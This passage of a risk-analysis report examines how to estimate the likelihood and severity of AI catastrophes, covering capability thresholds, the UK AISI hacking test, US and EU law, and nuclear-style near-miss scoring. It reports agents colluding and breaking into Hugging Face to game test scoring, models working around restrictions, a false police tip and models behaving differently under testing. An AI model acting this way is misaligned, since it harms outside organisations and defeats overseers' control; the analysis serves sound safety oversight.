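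Evidence about the separate steps is even scarcer, because criminals rarely publicise their failures. Murray and colleagues had no direct data on how much AI changes each step and relied on judgement. The change may become harder to measure, because criminals are starting to use AI routinely and there will soon be few attacks without it to compare against.

Estimates of the largest losses are almost entirely guesswork. Murray and colleagues note that damage per attack probably has a long tail, with rare disasters making up much of the average, but they asked experts for typical values and ranges and did not model the disasters separately. The model's starting figures imply 128 successful attacks a year. If 1 in 10,000 of them spread out of control and each did $10 billion of damage, that would add $128 million a year to the expected loss, more than doubling it. Such an attack would happen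 about once in 78 years, so the few years of data behind the model would probably contain none.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, is even harder to model. Researchers have no such catastrophe to learn from, and no standard list of steps like the one cybersecurity experts use to describe attacks. SaferAI's formula also doesn't fit well, because it starts with the number of human attackers.

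### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

All these methods need a list of things that could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for advanced AI this list is unknown. They contrast AI with new medicines, where doctors may not know the chance that a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. Many of the possible harms from AI have never happened, and no one has yet thought of some of them. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

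Under one proposal, one team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat this regularly. Separating them seems sensible, since the writers might overestimate the likelihood of their own best stories.

The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance. In 2024, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

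Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, so analysts can estimate its probability and cost. Suppose past AI incidents happened twice a year and cost $50 million each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The writers then describe a disaster that the underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion. This adds $200 million a year to the expected loss, so an analyst who used only past incidents would have missed two-thirds of the known risk.

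The process can also calm people down. If the underwriters find that the disaster requires several unlikely events in a row, they might lower its chance to 1 in 20,000, and it would then add only $2 million.

This is a good way to lengthen the list, but it leaves the probabilities almost as uncertain as before. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume the bomb had gone off and estimate only the losses. The exercise is a precedent for estimating consequences, but it doesn't show that underwriters can judge the chance of something that has never happened.

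Detail makes a scenario's losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to use. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that exact time is practically zero. To include the scenario in an expected loss, an analyst has to decide how many similar attacks it represents, and that choice could change the result enormously.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because some catastrophes will remain unimagined however many stories people write. For nuclear accidents, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the years without such an accident. The record for AI is very short, and by the rule of three, four years without an unforeseen catastrophe would put the upper bound on the frequency at 3 ÷ 4, or three every four years. Even that bound assumes that AI will be no more dangerous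 in the next few years than in the last four.

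## AI capability thresholds: rules that act before either half is known

Developers can't yet use models of AI-assisted attacks to determine whether a new AI model is safe to release. They have to decide anyway, and the leading developers rely mainly on what the model can do, which they can test. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of such thresholds, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since made such frameworks part of their rules.

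### From threat scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks shows how the method works:

1. **Describe a path to severe harm.** For example, criminals use a model to attack well-protected critical systems through flaws that nobody knew about.
2. **Work out what the model would have to be able to do.** It would have to find such flaws and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step.
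3. **Test whether it can.** Staff and outside experts give the model hacking tasks.
4. **Add the safeguards promised for that level.** These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and isolating it from the internet.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

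Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works in a similar way. It calls the thresholds "critical capability levels" and relies on early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons and speeding up AI research. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which explain how much risk it thinks remains with its safeguards in place, and why.

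### A worst case without a probability

Capability thresholds resemble worst-case dam design in that the developer assumes a severe outcome and asks what it would take to prevent it. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a danger if there is a plausible path to such harm, but it puts no number on "plausible", just as American dam engineers put none on "possible" rainfall.

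Probability enters OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* at the last step. The company promises to evaluate how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, and not to release a High model until the risk is "sufficiently minimized". This standard has no numerical limit, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model is ready for release. By contrast, nuclear regulators compare reactors with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and planners of Mars missions have their one-in-a-million limit.

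A model's capability level, like a dam's hazard class, doesn't account for the safeguards that protect the public from it. The level can also change while the model stays the same, because better tools or more time to work make a model more capable.

The reasoning resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and has the same weakness. Cyberattacks have no known maximum size, so someone still has to decide how much protection is enough.

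### How OpenAI reached a "Critical" rating

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Before it had finished testing, it tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements.

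A developer that takes precautions because it cannot rule out that a model is Critical does not need to estimate the probability, but it is betting that the probability is high enough to justify the cost. If the precautions cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is Critical, they are worthwhile when the chance that it is Critical exceeds 2%.

The precautions took considerable time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks because of the evidence about Astra and the July break-in by other OpenAI agents. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

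On 1 September the company settled the rating. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

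Astra had scored 100% on a test of attacking known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

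This is strong evidence that Astra can break well-defended software, but the rating also depends on what counts as "many" critical systems. A browser and an operating system are only two, though both may have a great many users. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed more than 60% of them.

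### The UK's test of a hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had not planted any route in for the models to find, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The models had a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to obtain a credential for the main administrator account in the research department. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the network.

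Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, because a model with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. That figure applies only under the conditions of the test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists in detail:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
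- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. The network had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Because the models succeeded every time, the test also can't show how much harder a network they could have beaten.

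To do harm outside a test, an attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, gain a foothold in a real network, stay ahead of its defenders and then take it over. The test measured only the final step. With invented probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 5 for the other steps, the chance of success per attempt is:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.8%

If the safeguards failed once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10, the result would be 0.008%. Before the Astra models, the final step was close to impossible for an AI working alone on a network like this one, so the other steps hardly mattered. Now those other steps largely determine the likelihood, and the test provides no figures for them.

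The cost of a run also affects likelihood, because attackers can repeat cheap attacks often. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. If each had an independent 1% chance of success against a real network, the chance of at least one success would be about 45%.

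The test shows even less about severity. Stealing a company's research could ruin it, but the harm would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To estimate the largest losses, analysts would need to know how many hospitals, banks or power companies share the same weaknesses, and how quickly they could recover.

CursDeGuvernare reports that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The behaviour supports it only in part, because the rating concerns hardened targets and nobody was defending this one. AISI plans to strengthen the next version of the target and to start some runs from outside the network.

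### What the safeguards change

OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's main evidence was about likelihood. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But the refusal rate can't be converted directly into a chance of harm, because real attempts wouldn't be independent, OpenAI has other defences, such as programs that scan conversations for signs of abuse, and one harmful answer is rarely enough for a whole attack.

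A model could also attack systems on its own, without a malicious user. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In September, however, AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. The two results are compatible because the situations were different, but they show that one test of a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do in a different situation. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

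OpenAI has since organised its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### Acting on a forecast

Astra had at least shown the ability that triggered its rating. A developer could also treat a threshold as met before any model has crossed it, because the developer expects future models to cross it. This could happen with a threshold for the ability to speed up AI research, such as the one in Anthropic's policy.

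A forecast is useful when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose a model will cross a threshold in six months and the safeguards take nine months to build. A developer who starts building them at the crossing will have no safeguards for the next nine months, while one who starts now will lack them for only three months after the crossing. If the forecast is wrong, the developer who started now has spent money on some protection too early.

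But such a forecast estimates the likelihood of a capability, not the likelihood of harm. A developer could be 90% sure that AI will greatly speed up its research, and the resulting chance of a catastrophe could still be 10% or 1 in 100,000. The forecast doesn't indicate severity either, because faster research isn't itself a harm and may produce better medicines or safeguards as well as more dangerous models. The clearest danger is that people will have less time to react. If progress doubles in speed, models will advance as much during a six-month safety review as they used to in a year.

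Outsiders will also find a forecast harder to check than a test result, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have set numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack like the one on Zero Energy, with no human guidance, could therefore count if it did enough damage.

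New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same figures. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, then defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended law has no such ban.

| | How severe | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
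| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A plausible path, then "sufficiently minimized" |
| EU code of practice | No fixed figure | The developer must estimate it |

The American figures are fairly consistent with each other. If a life is worth $10 million, 51 deaths are a loss of about $510 million, roughly half the financial threshold. In the MIT survey of AI experts, the financial threshold for a catastrophe was only a hundredth of the value of the deaths. However, the American laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so an event much less severe than 51 deaths can qualify as a catastrophe.

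Neither California nor New York sets a maximum probability for such an incident. Both require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define their capability thresholds. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A developer could follow a weak framework, so the laws mostly help outsiders see what developers have promised and whether they have done it.

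The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by requiring signatories to model how a severe harm could happen and to estimate both its probability and its severity, in numbers or in words. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories compare their estimates with risk levels they set in advance, leaving a safety margin. The code defines these levels mainly by capability but lets developers add estimates of risk. An estimate can be as loose as "low" or "moderate", so it may not be much more precise than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

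### Three words in the AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that lawyers and engineers could read each of the main terms in several ways. They discuss the Act's general risk classes, such as "high-risk" systems used in hiring or the courts, but the same ambiguities also apply to powerful general-purpose models.

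Probability depends on how the event is defined. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a serious harm in any one conversation, and people have a million conversations with it every day. The chance of at least one serious harm in a year is then about 97%, and a developer could truthfully report either number.

Someone who equates probability with observed frequency would also assign zero probability to any harm that hasn't happened yet. That rewards developers for collecting little data. Using an upper bound instead, as in the rule of three, gives developers a reason to keep testing, because the bound falls from about 3% after 100 uses without harm to 0.03% after 10,000.

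Severity has no natural unit when the harm is to privacy, free expression or democracy. The European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts do when they decide one right outweighs another. A ranking can sort systems into classes, but it can't be multiplied by a probability to give an expected loss.

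**Combination** is the term that makes the most difference. The obvious reading is expected loss, but a regulator could also look at severity first and estimate probability only for systems that could do great harm, or start with probability instead. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | 100,000 deaths | 10 deaths |
| Chance per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 |
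| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 5 |

A regulator who acts when a system's expected deaths exceed one a year would regulate only B. One who first screens for systems that could kill more than 1,000 people would examine only A, and one who first screens for systems with more than a 1% chance of failure would examine only B.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act puts severity first and then weighs the risk against a system's benefits and the cost of regulation. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. It also classifies uses as high-risk based on how much harm they could do, and then lets a provider argue that its own system poses no significant risk. Capability thresholds follow the same order, since developers first ask whether a model could contribute to severe harm and then how likely that harm is.

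If developers answer the second question themselves, they can pick the interpretation that puts their system in a lower class. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

### Thresholds on capability or on risk?

In principle, a threshold on risk is better than one on capability. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and a few vetted users while anyone can download the other. A capability threshold also leaves out what a model tends to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and that AI developers' practices often don't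 fit those standards.

Suppose regulators allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that criminals use a given model to cause a catastrophe as California defines it. Assume 100 criminal groups try each year and the safeguards stop 99% of them. One group then gets through in an average year, so the model is acceptable only if that group's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards stop 99.99%, the acceptable chance rises to 1 in 100. A developer who wanted to release a more capable model could therefore justify it with a more optimistic estimate of its safeguards, and nobody could easily show that the estimate was wrong.

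Capability is much easier to measure than the probability or severity of harm, and developers can measure it before they release a model or finish its safeguards. AISI could check OpenAI's judgement of Astra by running its own test, but no comparable test exists for how many criminals will try to misuse the model. This is a strong argument for using capability to decide when a model needs closer examination, but a weaker one for using it to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. That decision depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, and a high score on a hacking test doesn't establish either.

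The EU code's mixture is therefore sensible, provided developers publish the assumptions behind their estimates and outsiders can challenge them. It will also become more necessary as models pass the existing thresholds. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its framework can't distinguish Astra from a later model that is far better at hacking. OpenAI plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models can do.

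## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents: what a near miss can tell

Capability tests don't show how often AI models will do serious harm, and so far there are no AI catastrophes to count. Nuclear regulators also had very few accidents to count, so they studied near misses, events that went part of the way to a serious accident and then stopped. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without causing a catastrophe. Treating the break-in as a near miss is a good way to test whether the nuclear method works for AI.

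### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The outside committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended learning more from events at working plants. The NRC started a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC calls near misses "precursors".

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. Analysts take the plant's event tree and give a probability of 1 to everything that actually went wrong. They leave the remaining steps at their usual probabilities and calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. If a safety device was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The cut-offs are:

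- **Precursor:** at least 1 in 1 million
- **Important precursor:** at least 1 in 10,000
- **Significant precursor:** at least 1 in 1,000, which the NRC reports to Congress

In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina shorted out during a storm, and the plant lost power from the grid. Both backup generators started, but one couldn't deliver power because a circuit breaker failed to close. Operators closed the breaker almost two and a half hours later. The NRC scored the event at 1 in 500.

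The invented event tree for a reactor with two generators happens to give the same answer. The grid and one generator have failed, so each gets a probability of 1. The other generator fails with a probability of 0.02, and operators fail to restore power in time with a probability of 0.1:

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both generators, the first failure makes the second much more likely, and the score rises to about 1 in 86.

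### Estimating a rare accident from many smaller events

Adding up the scores and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the core damage frequency. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first attempt. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated one case of severe core damage per 430 reactor-years. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave an estimate of one per 6,250 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems and extra protection, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the first estimate was also higher because it included the Three Mile Island accident.

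No American reactor suffered core damage between 1987 and 1997, but Sattison's counts for those years can still produce an estimate. In the table, each group's contribution is the number of events times a typical score for that group, except for the top group, where it is the sum of the three actual scores.

| Chance of going on to core damage | Events | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 3 | 0.011 |
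| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 58 | 0.018 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 87 | 0.0003 |
| **Total** | **232** | **0.032** |

The country had a little over 100 reactors, so these 11 years amount to roughly 1,100 reactor-years. Dividing 0.032 by 1,100 gives about 1 in 34,000 per reactor-year, not far from the average of 1 in 20,000 in more recent assessments. Without the near misses, analysts would know only that there had been no accident, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 370 per reactor-year.

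The estimate is rough. It leaves out another 238 events that analysts considered potentially significant but impractical to analyse, and including them would raise it. But adding up scores also counts some of the danger more than once, because each event's score covers the whole remaining path to core damage. Losing the grid is one step along that path, and losing a generator as well is a second. In the two-generator example, the scores of the near misses would add up to about four times the true rate.

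### What the agents did

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test on 8 July. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

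The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. This was a serious crime by human standards, but the known harm is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that California counts as a catastrophe.

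### How often does this happen?

To estimate a frequency, analysts need the number of events and the number of times one could have happened. METR's figures seem to provide both. The share of agents that joined the attack was 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

The attack is more accurately counted as one event with 700 participants than as 700 events, because the agents were not independent trials. They recruited one another, and most were copies of the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If each of 20,000 agents had decided separately, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of attacking, one would have attacked on average, and 700 would practically never have done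 so.

Copies of one model are not independent even if they can't communicate. Suppose one new model in ten tends to join such attacks and the other nine never do. A company runs 1,000 copies of a harmless model and sees no attacks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of an attack per run. The company's next model still has a 10% chance of having the tendency, and if it does, hundreds of copies could attack at once.

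The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some of those tasks may have been impossible. Agents with ordinary tasks would probably attack much less often, so a rate from this test can't be applied to everyday use.

Anthropic has published better figures for the number of runs. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three break-ins at outside organisations across six of those runs. Anthropic says that in August it found a fourth break-in, making seven runs in all, and then widened its search to about 481 million records. The rate is about 1 in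 23,500 runs in the first search and 1 in 69 million records in the second.

Neither figure is very useful. Many of the 481 million records had nothing to do with hacking, and all four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a setup error had left the internet accessible. The most relevant number would be how many runs had that error. Even with that number, the four break-ins would be better evidence about one faulty setup than about AI testing in general.

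### How many events went unseen?

The number of known events is a minimum. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents communicating in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test.

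Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026. Two of the organisations its models had broken into had not noticed. The wider search found all four known break-ins and no others as severe, which is reassuring. But a search that detects only 47% of break-ins would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The wider search could therefore have missed about as many as it found, or even more if the unknown break-ins look different from the known ones.

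### What stood between the break-in and serious harm?

The attack stopped partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July and partly because Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. The damage was also limited because the agents were only trying to get a passing score and apparently did not aim to harm anyone. OpenAI had not designed any of these limits as a safeguard. An agent with a different task might have attacked a hospital with weaker defences, and its run might have lasted longer.

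METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers can sometimes investigate this by re-running a model from a chosen point in the record. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance the first time.

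Re-running a model comes closer than anything else to a nuclear precursor score. If the model carries on in seven of ten re-runs, the probability for that step is roughly 70%, whereas nobody can repeat the storm at Catawba. But re-running shows only what the model would do, not how defenders would respond, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation. It also requires access to the model. METR could not re-run the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.

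### Why the break-in has no score

To score the break-in as the NRC scores a plant event, analysts would have to estimate the probability of every remaining step to a catastrophe. Here are three sets of guesses, all invented:

| Remaining step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents attack a system that many lives depend on | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody stops them in time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
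| The damage is catastrophic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **Score** | **1 in 10 million** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 40** |

By the NRC's cut-offs, the break-in could be a significant precursor or too minor to count as one. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody can yet turn it into a probability.

Nuclear analysts can do this because they agree on which outcome to worry about, know which safety systems are meant to prevent it, and have test records for the pumps and generators. Sattison writes that a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough for analysts to be confident that they include the possible accidents. No model of AI catastrophe is close to that standard.

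The nuclear programme didn't have good models at first either. It used one generic set of event trees for each of the two American reactor types, with only four kinds of starting event. These were too crude to judge individual plants but good enough for a rough industry-wide estimate. AI analysts could likewise start with a narrow outcome, such as an agent under test disrupting an outside organisation for more than a day. They could estimate some steps from re-runs and others from how often organisations detect ordinary intrusions, but a score for human extinction would still be guesswork.

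### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

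In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police had marked it as spam, so the last safeguard again belonged to the recipient. The tip was dated 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the delay "unacceptable", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

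Anthropic describes most of these events as persistence, meaning that a model couldn't finish its task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Hugging Face attack began in much the same way, so the October events may be of a kind that can lead to a break-in. If models worked around restrictions 1,000 times a year and 1 in 200 of these cases led to a break-in, there would be five break-ins a year. Nobody has measured what share of cases lead to a break-in, and some of the October events may not be of this kind. Haiku, for example, seems to have been making up sample text for a form rather than overcoming an obstacle.

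The October report also isn't evidence that such behaviour is becoming more common. Anthropic found the events in a review it began in July because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. More searching finds more incidents even if the rate stays the same. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so the past rate is a poor guide to the future one.

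### What incident reports would have to record

American nuclear plants must file a standard-format report on every departure from their licence conditions and every failure of a safety function. The NRC has inspectors at each plant, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts needed all the reports to find the precursors, which appeared in fewer than 1% of those in the first study.

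The rules for AI mostly cover the worst events. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, and US officials said in October that companies must notify anyone their models' security incidents affect. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. To estimate frequency and severity, analysts would also need to know:

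- how many similar runs ended without an incident, for each model and type of task
- which runs used the same model or setup, and which agents could communicate
- which safeguards failed, which ones worked and which ones the event never reached
- who discovered the event, how long it took, and what share of the records they searched
- what finally stopped it, and how often the model stops when researchers re-run it from the same point
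- the harm, in deaths, money or another stated unit

Companies have reasons not to publish all this. OpenAI removed some numbers from METR's report to protect its intellectual property, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the break-in. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also look worse than one that doesn't search at all. Regulators could reduce this problem by not penalising companies for minor incidents they report promptly, and by checking samples of the records.
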